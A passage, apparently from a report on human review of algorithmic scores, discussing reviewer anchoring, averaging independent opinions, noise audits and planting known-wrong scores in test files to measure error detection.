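|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5.8 | 100 | 125 |
| 4 | 5 | 3.9 | 25 | 106 |
| 16 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 6 | 102 |

A single reviewer is more consistent after seeing the score, but a group of sixteen is more consistent without seeing it. If the score is badly wrong, showing it to reviewers removes almost all the accuracy gained by adding more of them. An agency that pays for several opinions should therefore collect them before anyone sees the score or talks to a colleague. It can then combine the opinions with the score, giving the score less weight when there are more reviewers.

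Averaging can't directly produce a yes-or-no decision, and few agencies can afford to have four people review every file. It works best for a small number of consequential cases. Averaging may also make it harder to show that a particular person had authority over the result, so an agency would need to make someone responsible for the final decision and let them depart from the average.

### Auditing the reviewers

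A noise audit of reviewers requires less change to the ordinary process than any of these designs. If two people independently review each of 200 files and disagree about 20 percent of them, the margin of error for that rate is about 5.5 percentage points. An office that decides 10,000 cases a year would need to review only 2 percent of them twice. Separating level noise from pattern noise would require another set of files that every reviewer judges.

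Measurement alone changes nothing, but agencies can use the results to resolve disagreements. The best evidence is the randomised trial of joint restaurant inspections in King County. The inspectors did not use an algorithm, so nobody knows whether the method would work as well for people who review algorithmic scores.

The same audit could help an agency satisfy a regulator. If some of the test files contain scores the agency knows are wrong, the results show how many errors reviewers catch as well as how often they disagree. In the earlier example, reviewers in Office A would miss every planted error, those in Office B would catch them all, and those in Office C would each catch different ones. The agency would have to use closed or invented cases, since it could not knowingly attach a false score to a real pending application. Reviewers who know they are being tested will probably read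 more carefully than usual, so the agency should mix the test files with ordinary work where it can.
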